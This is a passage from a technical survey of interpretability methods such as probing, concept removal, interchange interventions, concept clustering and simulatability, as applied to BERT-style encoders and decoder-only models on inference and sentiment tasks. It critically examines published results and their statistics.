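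Accuracy can also hide large effects. Removing the combined property from a BERT trained on SNLI and HELP raised its NLI accuracy by 13.68 points, to 59.44%. A model that never answered "entailment" would score almost exactly the same, so the removal had probably reduced BERT to giving one answer. Removing the lexical relation from the RoBERTa without HELP training raised accuracy by 8.99 points. That model treats downward contexts as upward, so it applies the lexical relation in the wrong direction on half the data and could well do better without it. Someone looking only for a drop in accuracy would conclude that neither model used the property removed from it, but the label flip rate would have shown both effects.

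### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues then turned the test around. In what they call mnestic probing, they throw away everything except the directions that the probes found, and give the head

$$(I-P)\,\mathbf{h}=(R_1+\dots+R_n)\,\mathbf{h}.$$

They added the directions one round at a time and measured how fast NLI accuracy recovered. It recovered immediately with the directions for the entailment label or the combined property, and almost as fast with those for the lexical relation. The monotonicity directions did little better than random ones, and they concluded that they couldn't show monotonicity to be critical to the classifier.

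This ranking is expected from the structure of the task, whatever the model does. Mnestic probing measures whether a property is enough by itself. The lexical relation alone determines the label for many sentence pairs, because a pair with two unrelated words is never an entailment. Monotonicity alone carries no information about the label, so even a model that handled it perfectly could not predict the label if monotonicity were all that remained in the vectors. The result is therefore poor evidence that monotonicity matters less to these models than the lexical relation does.

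The random comparison was also noisy. As few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes left it far lower. A single random baseline, like the one Elazar and colleagues used, can therefore mislead in either direction. The probe directions still raised accuracy more steadily than random ones, which is consistent with their containing information that the head uses.

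### When removal damages a model that never used the property

On NLI-XY, the test seems to have missed properties that the model needs. It can also falsely indicate that a model uses a property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) built an inference model that had no reason to use negation words and ran INLP on it to remove negation.

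Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions than in other MNLI pairs. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect contradictions, using only training pairs with the same value for negation so that negation couldn't help. Removing negation should therefore not have affected the model. But removing it with INLP eventually reduced the model to random guessing if negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the data used for the removal, though not if they were uncorrelated. Amnesic probing on the correlated data would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model depended on negation words.

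The two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the first coordinate $x$ now indicate contradiction and the second coordinate $y$ indicate negation, and let the model read only $x$. An ideal negation probe has the direction $(0,1)$, and projecting it out leaves $x$ untouched. If the probe learns $(3,4)$ instead, the projection changes the first coordinate to

$$x'=0.64\,x-0.48\,y.$$

The model's answers did not depend on negation before the removal, but now they do. For an input at $(1,3)$, the new value is −0.8, so the answer flips. Further rounds of removal take away more of $x$.

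Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can learn such a slanted direction even when $y$ alone would predict negation perfectly. This happens whenever $x$ helps to separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using $x$ then widens the margin. They expect every removal method that relies on a probe to have this problem. Mean projection doesn't use a probe, but it has a similar problem. If negated pairs are more often contradictions, their average vector differs from that of the other pairs in both $x$ and $y$, so the projection removes some of both.

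The part-of-speech results are vulnerable to this objection because a word's tag and its identity are closely tied. NLI-XY is less vulnerable, at least for monotonicity, which is uncorrelated with the label in that dataset. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method first on a model known not to use the property.

### Swapping representations between inputs

Removing a property gives the rest of the network a vector unlike any it normally receives. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) avoided this by replacing the vector with one from another real input.

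Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one noun, and in 1,202 of them the noun falls under "not". BERT trained on SNLI correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and 2.2% of the pairs with it. It had evidently learned the relations between words but not that negation reverses them. Further training on some of the negated pairs raised its accuracy to 90.0% on others whose nouns it hadn't seen under "not" in training.

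The labels follow from a short algorithm that finds the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should store the relation. In one pair, the premise has "not holding plants" and the hypothesis has "not holding flowers", so the label is entailment. In a second pair, the premise has "pugs" and the hypothesis has the broader noun "dogs". Copying the right vector from the second pair into the first should make BERT treat "flowers" as broader than "plants" and change its answer to neutral. Copying the vector from a pair with the same relation as the first should leave the answer unchanged.

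Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places, one at each of the 12 layers for [CLS] and for each of the two nouns. Probes recovered the relation from 34 of them, so probing couldn't narrow the choice. After trial swaps, the team settled on the vector of the hypothesis noun at layer 3 and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and the four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps changed the answer at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below $10^{-8}$.

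The largest group covers under 4% of the dataset, although the search was not exhaustive and looked at only one location. Random effects are also an easy baseline to beat. At layer 3 the vector may mainly encode which noun is there. Suppose the premise has "person", the hypothesis has "man", and the swap brings in "person" from a pair with "woman" in the premise and "person" in the hypothesis. A model that received only the new word would compare "person" with "person" and answer entailment, which is also what the algorithm predicts. Within a family of related nouns, word identity alone can therefore produce the same results as a stored relation. The largest group does draw on few nouns (13 of the 69 narrower terms in the dataset), which Geiger and colleagues read as a sign of a coherent semantic space. Under "not", the algorithm predicts neutral for this swap while word identity still gives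 entailment, so the negated examples in these groups are the ones that count as evidence for a stored relation.

Later work applied the method to MQNLI, an artificial dataset in which several words and quantifiers vary at once. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a BERT model partly follows the structure of the natural-logic procedure that generated the labels, while weaker models don't. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that BERT is about 90% accurate on this dataset and proposes using swaps during training to teach the model to fully represent the relations between matching phrases.

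### Changing the words instead of the vectors

One can also leave the vectors alone and edit the sentences. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, replaced the two swapped words in NLI-XY pairs and kept the context. Some replacements changed the lexical relation and with it the correct label. Others brought in new words with the same relation, so the label stayed the same. For each set $\mathcal{I}$ of original and edited pairs $(n,n')$, they computed the share of predictions that changed,

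$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(n,n')\in\mathcal{I}}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(n)\neq\hat{y}(n')\right].$$

This should be close to 100% for the relevant edits and close to zero for the irrelevant ones. Each set contained more than 22,000 edits.

| Model | Predictions changed, relevant edits | Predictions changed, irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.0% | 34.1% |
| BERT + HELP | 36.1% | 33.2% |
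| RoBERTa | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 75.4% | 27.6% |
| BART | 61.8% | 34.2% |
| BART + HELP | 76.6% | 26.8% |

BERT responded to new words, but hardly more when the lexical relation changed than when it didn't. RoBERTa responded to the relation, and more strongly after HELP training. Yet HELP training had lowered RoBERTa's probe accuracy for the relation, which on its own would have suggested that the model had come to rely on it less.

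RoBERTa trained on MNLI and HELP changes three answers in four when the relation between the words changes, so the relation clearly affects its predictions. Yet its accuracy moved by only 0.06 points when Rozanova and colleagues deleted the lexical relation from [CLS]. Either the removal was incomplete, or the model had used the relation before the last layer. The model also relies partly on shortcuts, since 28% of answers changed when they shouldn't have.

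The team made similar edits to the context. In the later version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024), RoBERTa without HELP training was among the models least sensitive to a change in monotonicity, and its predictions changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. A RoBERTa trained on four NLI datasets did no better, so a lack of training data isn't the reason. HELP training made RoBERTa and BART the most sensitive of the eight models, but RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, scored as entailment or not, fell from 94% to 67%. Findings about the HELP-trained model may therefore not hold for a model that is good at inference in general.

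Edits to the input don't show where in the network a property is represented, and they can't always show whether the model uses it correctly. For example, a model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the broader word, regardless of context, would change many of its answers after the relevant edits. The 2023 study suggests that the MNLI-trained RoBERTa may do this. But the edits need no probe, [CLS] vector or access to the weights, and they would work unchanged on a prompted Llama or Qwen. This makes them the easiest of these tests to carry over from encoders to decoder-only models.

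## Concept methods on decoder-only models

Input edits work the same way on any model, but concept methods depend on what the model's vectors contain. A prompted Llama and a fine-tuned BERT store different things in the vector that yields the answer. The clusters found by concept methods matched the predictions of decoder-only models less closely than those of models like BERT, and removing a concept usually lowered the decoder-only models' confidence much less. Results also varied widely among decoder-only models, so architecture probably does not fully explain the difference. All of these results come from tasks with a single input text.

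### What changes inside the model

The first token of a decoder-only model can't draw on the rest of the input, so the last prompt token has to take the place of BERT's [CLS]. Fine-tuning BERT adjusts the [CLS] vector to separate the task's labels, and the classifier's output depends only on that vector. A decoder-only model uses the last prompt token's vector to predict the next word, so the vector also reflects how the reply will begin, for example with a capital letter or the phrase "Based on". Clusters of these vectors could therefore group prompts by the form of the reply as well as by its content.

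The model also chooses its answer from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the final vector and $\mathbf{g}_y$ holds the output weights of token $y$, the probability of $y$ is

$$p(y)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{g}_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{y'})}.$$

Whether the model ranks "positive" above "negative" depends only on $\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{\text{positive}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{negative}})$, but the probability of "positive" also depends on every other token. Suppose a model assigns 10% to "positive", 8% to "negative", and the rest to openings such as "The". If an intervention swaps the first two probabilities, the label changes even though the probability of "positive" falls by only two points. In a two-label classifier that assigns 98% to its label, that probability has to fall by 48 points before the label changes. Drops in label probability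 are therefore not directly comparable between the two kinds of model.

For sentence pairs, the direction of attention matters most. The premise "The children are asleep" contradicts the hypothesis "The children are playing" and entails "The children are resting", assuming that both sentences describe the same children at the same moment. In a decoder-only model that reads the premise first, "asleep" has the same vector at every layer whichever hypothesis follows. A concept method has to assign it to the same concept in both cases. The same is true of "The children are" in the hypothesis. The relation between the sentences can appear at "playing" or "resting" at the earliest, and after that at any later token, including the last one in the prompt. In BERT, "asleep" can attend to "playing", so its vector can reflect the contradiction too. (If the prompt gives the hypothesis first, the hypothesis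 tokens are the ones that can't reflect the relation.)

In a decoder-only model, premise tokens can't attend to a hypothesis that comes after them. MNLI's annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, so if a researcher clusters all three pairs, each premise token contributes three identical vectors, one with each label. Identical vectors end up in the same cluster, so any cluster of premise tokens contains the three labels in equal shares and can't be class-based, however good the model is at inference. Explanations built from premise words would likewise show a user the same concept for the contradiction and the entailment. Encoders don't have this limit, so if someone found fewer class-based word clusters in Llama than in RoBERTa on MNLI, part of the difference would come from the attention pattern alone. The two architectures are better compared using [CLS] and the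 last prompt token, each of which can draw on both sentences.

A theoretical result in *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) leads to a similar restriction. The paper defines a concept as a hidden variable $z_i$ with a few possible values, such as tense or sentiment, and covers models trained to predict the next token. Under certain assumptions, the representation of a text $x$ is approximately a linear mixture of the values $\log p(z_i\mid x)$, where $x$ includes only the text so far. One assumption is that $x$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. At the end of an MNLI premise, all three inference labels are equally likely, so the label is as uncertain as it can be. The result can therefore apply to the label only once the model has read the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues also used this result to build a concept extraction method designed for decoder-only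 models from the start, and tested it on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

### LACOAT on Llama-2

Yu and colleagues tried LACOAT on Llama-2-7B-chat without fine-tuning it. They prompted the model to classify film reviews and Wikipedia comments, took the vector of the last prompt token as the equivalent of [CLS], and clustered only these vectors, leaving out ordinary words. They used 400 clusters for sentiment and 200 for toxicity. The sentiment results at selected layers were:

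| Layer (of 32) | Class-based clusters (of 400) | Sentences in a cluster that carries the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 399 | 2.88% |
| 8 | 42 | 1.94% |
| 12 | 120 | 22.11% |
| 16 | 244 | 64.18% |
| 24 | 281 | 75.64% |
| 32 | 267 | 71.02% |

At Llama-2's last layer, 67% of the clusters were class-based, and 71% of the sentences were in a cluster that matched the model's prediction, compared with about 99% for the fine-tuned encoders. The match in Llama-2 rose mostly between layers 8 and 16 and was highest at layer 24. The final layers may give more weight to the wording of the reply. The last layer was the natural choice for BERT, but for a prompted model it can slightly understate how well the vectors separate the labels.

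The layer-0 count can't reflect understanding, because the model hasn't processed anything at that point. The published figures suggest a cause, though Yu and colleagues don't comment on it. With a fixed prompt template, every prompt ends in the same token, so all the layer-0 vectors are identical and the clustering algorithm has no basis for grouping them. It could then produce one huge cluster and 399 clusters of one sentence each, which would always have a single label.

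Two other figures fit this inference. The reported match of 2.88% equals 399 of the 13,878 training sentences. The classifier that assigns new vectors to clusters had 97.55% accuracy at layer 0, whether it was allowed one guess, two or five. A classifier that always chose the huge cluster would have about 97.1% accuracy, and extra guesses wouldn't help it with a sentence that had a cluster to itself.

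Small clusters also inflate the count in less extreme cases. If two labels are equally common, $n$ sentences drawn at random all share a label with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 1/2 for two sentences and 1/16 for five. The share of class-based clusters therefore proves little without the cluster sizes.

On toxicity, only 44% of comments were in a matching cluster at the last layer, compared with about 99% for the encoders. The paper's text gives the share of class-based clusters as 83%, but its table lists 90 of 199, or 45%, which is much more consistent with the 44% match.

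Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the poor toxicity result. They found it hard to restrict Llama-2 to a one-word answer, so they assigned labels by searching each reply for "toxic" or "non-toxic". The model also refused to classify many comments because of their content, and they skipped these. Skipping comments shrinks the sample but doesn't by itself explain why the remaining comments matched so rarely. The free-form replies are a better explanation. If a reply starts with "Based on the comment", the model only has to predict "Based" from the vector at the last prompt token, and it may not determine the label until several words later. The method would then be reading the vector at too early a position.

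The step that assigns a new vector to a cluster was nearly as accurate on decoder-only models as on encoders. At the last layer, it was right 66% of the time on sentiment and 74% on toxicity.

### A codebook instead of a cluster tree

The first LACOAT study tested faithfulness only on RoBERTa. A later paper from the same group, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), tests faithfulness on decoder-only models. It also introduces VQLC, a method for finding concepts that is intended to replace hierarchical clustering, whose memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors.

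VQLC learns a codebook, a list of 400 vectors $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_{400}$ that each stand for one concept. A small network, the encoder, turns a vector $\mathbf{h}$ from the language model into a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of the same length. VQLC then picks the nearest entry in the codebook,

$$k^{*}=\arg\min_k\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{e}_k\rVert^2,$$

and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct $\mathbf{h}$ from that entry alone. (These two networks have nothing to do with encoder and decoder-only language models.) Training minimises

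$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2+0.25\,\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{e}_{k^{*}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards codebook entries that preserve information about the original vectors, and the second keeps each $\mathbf{z}$ close to its entry. The codebook entries move gradually towards the average of the vectors assigned to them, and the procedure restarts entries that no vector has used for a while. The language model itself doesn't change. After training, all tokens with the same entry form a latent concept, and the average of their $\mathbf{z}$ vectors represents it. A new token simply goes to the nearest entry, so VQLC doesn't need LACOAT's separately trained classifier.

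On Qwen2.5-3B, VQLC processed 500,000 vectors in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB of GPU memory. K-means, a standard fast clustering method, took about seven minutes for the same number but used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering took about three and a half hours for 100,000 vectors, needed 229 GB of RAM for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. Scale matters for natural language inference because the first study could cluster only 9,000 MNLI pairs. The full training set has 392,702 pairs, each with one readout vector, which VQLC could handle easily.

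### Removing a concept from a prompted model

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues projected the assigned concept's vector out of the [CLS] vector or the last prompt token's vector, as amnesic probing does with a probe's direction. They recorded how much the model's confidence changed and how often its label did. They compared LACOAT, K-means and VQLC on film reviews, toxic comments and AG News, a set of news items with four topics. The results on film reviews were:

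| Model | Type | Confidence change, LACOAT | Labels changed, LACOAT | Confidence change, VQLC | Labels changed, VQLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 0.502 | 51.0% | 0.495 | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 0.484 | 35.0% | 0.493 | 45.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Decoder-only | 0.041 | 31.5% | 0.060 | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Decoder-only | 0.063 | 5.9% | 0.090 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Decoder-only | – | – | 0.296 | 44.2% |
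| Gemma-3-4B | Decoder-only | – | – | 0.029 | 2.7% |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison with sparse autoencoders, which didn't include LACOAT.

Yu and colleagues report that VQLC's gains over the other two methods are clearest on decoder-only models. VQLC produced the largest confidence change in five of the six settings with Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, but in only one of three with RoBERTa. This advantage doesn't mean that concepts explain decoder-only models better. On film reviews, VQLC's effect on Llama-2's confidence was about 50% larger than LACOAT's, but only about an eighth of VQLC's effect on RoBERTa's confidence.

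The gap between architectures looks larger than it is when measured by confidence, at least for Llama-2. Removing LACOAT's concept changed 31.5% of Llama-2's labels and 35.0% of RoBERTa's, although the change in confidence was about twelve times larger in RoBERTa. On AG News, Llama-2's confidence changed by only 0.026, yet 35% of its labels changed. This would be expected if Llama-2 spread its probability over many possible ways to begin its answer, so that the label words had little probability to begin with. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, the change in confidence, read as a percentage, was close to the share of changed labels on every task, as if the model were almost certain of each answer and its confidence in that answer then either held or fell to nearly zero. The effect of removing a concept from Qwen2.5 was small by both measures.

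The encoder figures look like a ceiling. If a classifier is almost certain of its answer and then loses all information about the input, its confidence should fall by about 0.50 with two labels and 0.75 with four. Removing LACOAT's concepts lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.484 and 0.481 on the two-label tasks and by 0.722 on AG News. The corresponding drops for BERT were 0.502, 0.480 and 0.748. As in LACOAT's subtraction test, the concept's average vector probably points in nearly the same direction as the vector it is removed from. If the cosine between them is 0.99, the projection leaves a vector with only 14% of the original length. The test then shows that the classifier depends on the whole vector, but provides little information about the concept. This would also explain why the three methods score almost the same on most of the encoder settings.

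None of these tests included a random direction, or another concept with the same label, as a control. The VQLC test has a further problem because its concept vectors are averages of $\mathbf{z}$, the output of VQLC's own small network, but the projection removes them from $\mathbf{h}$. This makes sense only if the network leaves the coordinates mostly unchanged. Yu and colleagues designed the network to stay close to the original space, but part of VQLC's advantage could still come from the change of coordinates rather than from better groups. Averaging the original vectors in the same groups would test this.

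The results also depended on the settings. For RoBERTa on film reviews, starting the codebook from random values instead of widely spaced training vectors lowered the share of changed labels from 45.6% to 29.3%. This drop is larger than the difference between VQLC and LACOAT. The authors acknowledge that codebook size and other settings need careful tuning. They chose the codebook size using RoBERTa on AG News, with the same faithfulness measures they later used to compare the methods.

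Three language models also served as judges, ranking the concepts by how well they explained each prediction. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of twelve settings, including all three with Qwen2.5 but none of the three with Llama-2. For Llama-2 on film reviews, the judges preferred LACOAT's concepts, even though removing VQLC's concepts changed the model's output more. The judges' rankings therefore don't necessarily show which concepts affect the output most.

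### Why the gap is not evidence about architecture

Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B are both decoder-only models and small compared with Llama-2. Removing VQLC's concepts on film reviews changed 44.2% of Qwen3.5's labels and 2.7% of Gemma's. Qwen3.5 was also far more sensitive than Qwen2.5-3B, an earlier model from the same family. Its result is close to those for the fine-tuned encoders, so one-way attention alone doesn't make the effect small.

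The comparison with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. On film reviews with Qwen3.5, Yu and colleagues grouped tokens by their most active autoencoder feature, averaged the vectors in each group and removed that average. This changed 2.1% of the labels, compared with 44.2% for VQLC. Other researchers had trained the autoencoder for general use, whereas VQLC had learned its codebook from the reviews. The autoencoders did better on other tasks. On AG News, for example, switching off the five most active features changed 19.3% of Gemma's labels, slightly more than the 17.6% for VQLC. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model, the task and exactly what is removed.

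The fine-tuned encoder and the prompted decoder-only model differ in several ways, including size (little more than a hundred million parameters against billions) and the amount of training text. Llama-2-7B-chat was also trained in how to converse and when to refuse. Fine-tuning is the most likely single cause of the gap, because it pushes the [CLS] vectors of different labels apart, which almost guarantees clear clusters. A prompted model was not trained to arrange its vectors that way. It needs only a difference along the direction that separates the label words, and clustering can miss that difference, as it may have done with BERT on MNLI.

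Neither paper tests natural language inference (NLI) on a decoder-only model. The later paper drops MNLI and adds news topics. It proposes studying token-by-token generation and reasoning next, but even a test with one-word answers to NLI prompts would be new.

### Predicting a model from its concepts

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applied this test, known as simulatability, to DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), T5 (an encoder-decoder model) and a prompted Llama-3-8B. A second language model took the place of a human. It read a description of the task, the concepts that mattered for each class and, in some versions, examples of the tested model's predictions. It then predicted the tested model's outputs on new texts, which came without explanations. The score is the share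 it predicted correctly.

The ranking of concept methods carried over fairly well from DistilBERT to Llama-3-8B. Independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders took the top two places for both models, and two methods based on the directions of greatest variance did badly for both. The value of having an explanation seemed to depend on the model. Giving no explanation came third for DistilBERT, ahead of several concept methods, but shared last place for Llama-3-8B. Architecture may not be the cause, because giving no explanation also came sixth of seven for a DistilBERT retrained to produce only non-negative values. The ranks also don't show how large the differences were. The four datasets covered occupations, film reviews (two sets) and emotions in tweets, all with one text per input.

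Poché and colleagues describe their setup as a form of concept bottleneck model. Such a model first scores a set of concepts and then computes its label from those scores alone, so the answer must depend on the concepts. People usually choose and label the concepts, which takes a lot of work. ConSim instead extracts them from a trained model, reconstructs the model's vector from the concept scores, and passes the reconstructed vector to the output layer.

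For natural language inference, a bottleneck would need concepts that describe the sentence pair. In the earlier example with guitars and banjos, a bottleneck with a linear output can't produce the right labels from separate concepts such as "the premise mentions a guitar" and "the hypothesis mentions a banjo". It needs a concept like "the two sentences name different instruments". In a decoder-only model, the bottleneck would have to compute that concept from a vector at or after the word in the second sentence that decides the label.

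A follow-up study casts doubt on simulatability scores in general. In the original experiments, explanations made no clear difference when the second model could see the real class names. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found small gains with three of the four language models they used as guessers, and a reversed pattern with the fourth. They suspect that the guessers mostly solve the task themselves. They balanced the test so that the model under study was right on half of the texts and wrong on the other half. Always guessing the correct label would then score 0.5. Without any examples or explanations, the guesser scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If it matches every correct prediction and a share $q$ of the errors, a score of 0.7 requires

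$$0.5+0.5\,q=0.7,\qquad q=0.4,$$

so it reproduced at least 40% of the errors just by reading the texts. The two models probably find the same texts misleading.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. A deliberately empty explanation, which gives the name of the predicted class as the concept, beat every real concept method because it let the guesser match the labels to the classes. An explanation can therefore score well without containing any information about how the model works.

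Neither simulatability study includes NLI, where both problems would probably be serious. Current language models can label most sentence pairs without help, and with only three labels, a concept can easily reveal the hidden one. For example, LACOAT summarizes a contradiction cluster in MNLI as "semantic incongruity", which would identify the hidden label almost as well as the word "contradiction". Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in the test and always comparing concepts with the class names, and both safeguards would also suit an NLI version.

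## Probes and directions carried between tasks in decoder-only models

Concept methods produce separate clusters for each task, so they can't easily show whether a model uses the same part of its vectors for two tasks. A direction is easier to compare, because a researcher can find it with one task and then read or change it in the same model during another. Researchers have found a direction for sentiment in decoder-only models and trained probes that detect a model's wrong answers to both sentiment and NLI questions. Such probes have worked much less well when moved between different kinds of task. In those cases, the model may have no feature common to both tasks, or the probe may have missed one.

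### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short artificial film reviews in which an adjective and a verb expressed the sentiment, collected the adjectives' vectors, and used five methods to compute a direction from negative to positive. The simplest method subtracted the average negative vector from the average positive one. Three others used a linear probe, K-means with two clusters, and the direction of greatest variance.

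The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), also uses the model's output. It looks for a unit vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ such that swapping one component between a positive and a negative review changes the prediction as much as possible. The swap replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\bigl[\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{other}}-\mathbf{h})\bigr]\,\boldsymbol{\theta},$$

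which leaves the rest of the vector as it was.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. The direction also reflects more than a word's usual polarity. In "Don't doubt it", the vector for "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive by layer 10. Negated words changed sides in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on the method.

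Tigges and colleagues tested whether the direction affects predictions by swapping the component along it between positive and negative texts in a single layer of Pythia-1.4B. They did this on artificial reviews with new adjectives and on film-review phrases from the SST dataset that the model had classified correctly. The table shows the best layer for each method.

| Method | Predictions flipped, artificial reviews | Predictions flipped, SST |
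|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Greatest variance | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The SST column is a transfer test, since all the directions came from artificial reviews. Every method lost much of its effect there, even though both tasks were about sentiment in film reviews.

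The team then removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B. They used SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly without training examples, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction lowered it to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction for sentiment than a probe's accuracy would be.

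Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half the full effect. Commas have no sentiment, but the model had stored the sentiment of the preceding words there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation and compare it to BERT's [CLS] token, which, unlike the comma, was designed for this purpose.

They found the same in short stories where one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Changing the information stored at the two commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as changing the words before them (38%). In a version with full stops, the punctuation mattered more when more irrelevant text followed each statement. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each one, the full stops had 15% more effect than the statements.

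An explanation that highlighted a comma could be faithful here, even though it would look wrong to most readers. A concept method that clusters only content words would miss the information stored at the comma. In an NLI prompt that puts the premise first, only the full stop after the hypothesis could store the inference label this way.

Newer models have a shared sentiment direction too, but it accounts for only a small part of how positive and negative texts differ. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write good and bad versions of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they subtracted the vector of each bad version from that of the good one, then averaged these differences over the training events to get a direction. This direction had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98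 with the average difference for new events, but it accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

The two results are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies from text to text. Each average over the test events covers 33 events in four tones or for four audiences, or 132 differences. If the shared direction makes up 19% of each squared length and the rest is random, the expected cosine is about

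$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{0.19+0.81/132}}\approx 0.98 .$$

A cosine this high therefore shows that a common direction exists, but not that it makes up most of the difference.

Du and colleagues could predict tone and audience from the remainder better than with shuffled labels, so it was not just noise. Adding the tone components while Llama generated text moved its output towards the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of the outputs. A probe trained on reviews in one style could pick up these components along with sentiment and then do worse on reviews in another style.

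### Part of speech as a rule to infer

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study to POS tagging in a decoder-only model, *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, but they addressed a different question from the BERT studies. They showed Llama-3.1-8B a few sentences, each followed by its first word of a certain part of speech, such as its first noun. The model had to infer the rule and apply it to a new sentence. The six rules covered nouns, adjectives, verbs, adverbs, prepositions and pronouns, and a control used random words as the answers.

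Han and colleagues measured "task decodability". They took the vector of the token just before the answer, found its ten nearest neighbours among vectors from 100 prompts per rule, and predicted the rule by a vote among them. The score is the share of correct votes. It measures how well one can tell which rule a prompt follows, whereas the tagging probes on BERT measured how well one can tell whether a particular word is a noun.

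Llama tended to apply a rule more accurately when the rule was easier to identify from the vectors. With ten examples, the prompts for nouns and pronouns formed distinct groups, while those for adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the random control. The correlation held in larger and smaller models and in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

To test for a causal link, the team replaced the output of a layer with the average from prompts where the model had inferred the rule correctly. For rules that were easy to identify, such as nouns and verbs, this improved performance by up to about 14%, and using the average from the random control lowered it by up to about 15%. For adjectives and prepositions, the changes were about 2% and 6%. They also tried fine-tuning and a more informative prompt, with these results for the POS rules:

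| Condition | Task decodability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% |

Han and colleagues take these results as further evidence that better task encoding improves performance. But the better prompt made the rule as easy to identify as fine-tuning the early layers did, and accuracy with the prompt was still 35 points lower. So being able to identify the rule is clearly not enough, though it may be necessary. Fine-tuning must have improved something else as well, perhaps the search for the right word.

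The same distinction matters for NLI prompts that include worked examples. A high decodability score could show that the model had identified the task as inference, but not whether it had determined how the premise and hypothesis relate.

### A direction for correct answers

A sentiment probe has no output for "entailment". One way around this is to train a probe to classify answers as correct or incorrect, since correctness means the same thing for a film review as for a pair of sentences. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this without using labels for which answers are correct.

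Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adds each of two possible answers to a question. A film review becomes two texts, one ending in "Positive" and the other in "Negative", and exactly one of them is correct. CCS first subtracts the average vector for each ending, so that the answer word itself doesn't separate the two. It then fits a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being correct, by minimising the average of

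$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of giving both texts a probability of one half.

The ten datasets included two for sentiment (IMDB and Amazon reviews) and two for NLI (RTE and QNLI). The others covered topics, story completion, question answering and common sense. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on transfer, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues conclude that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

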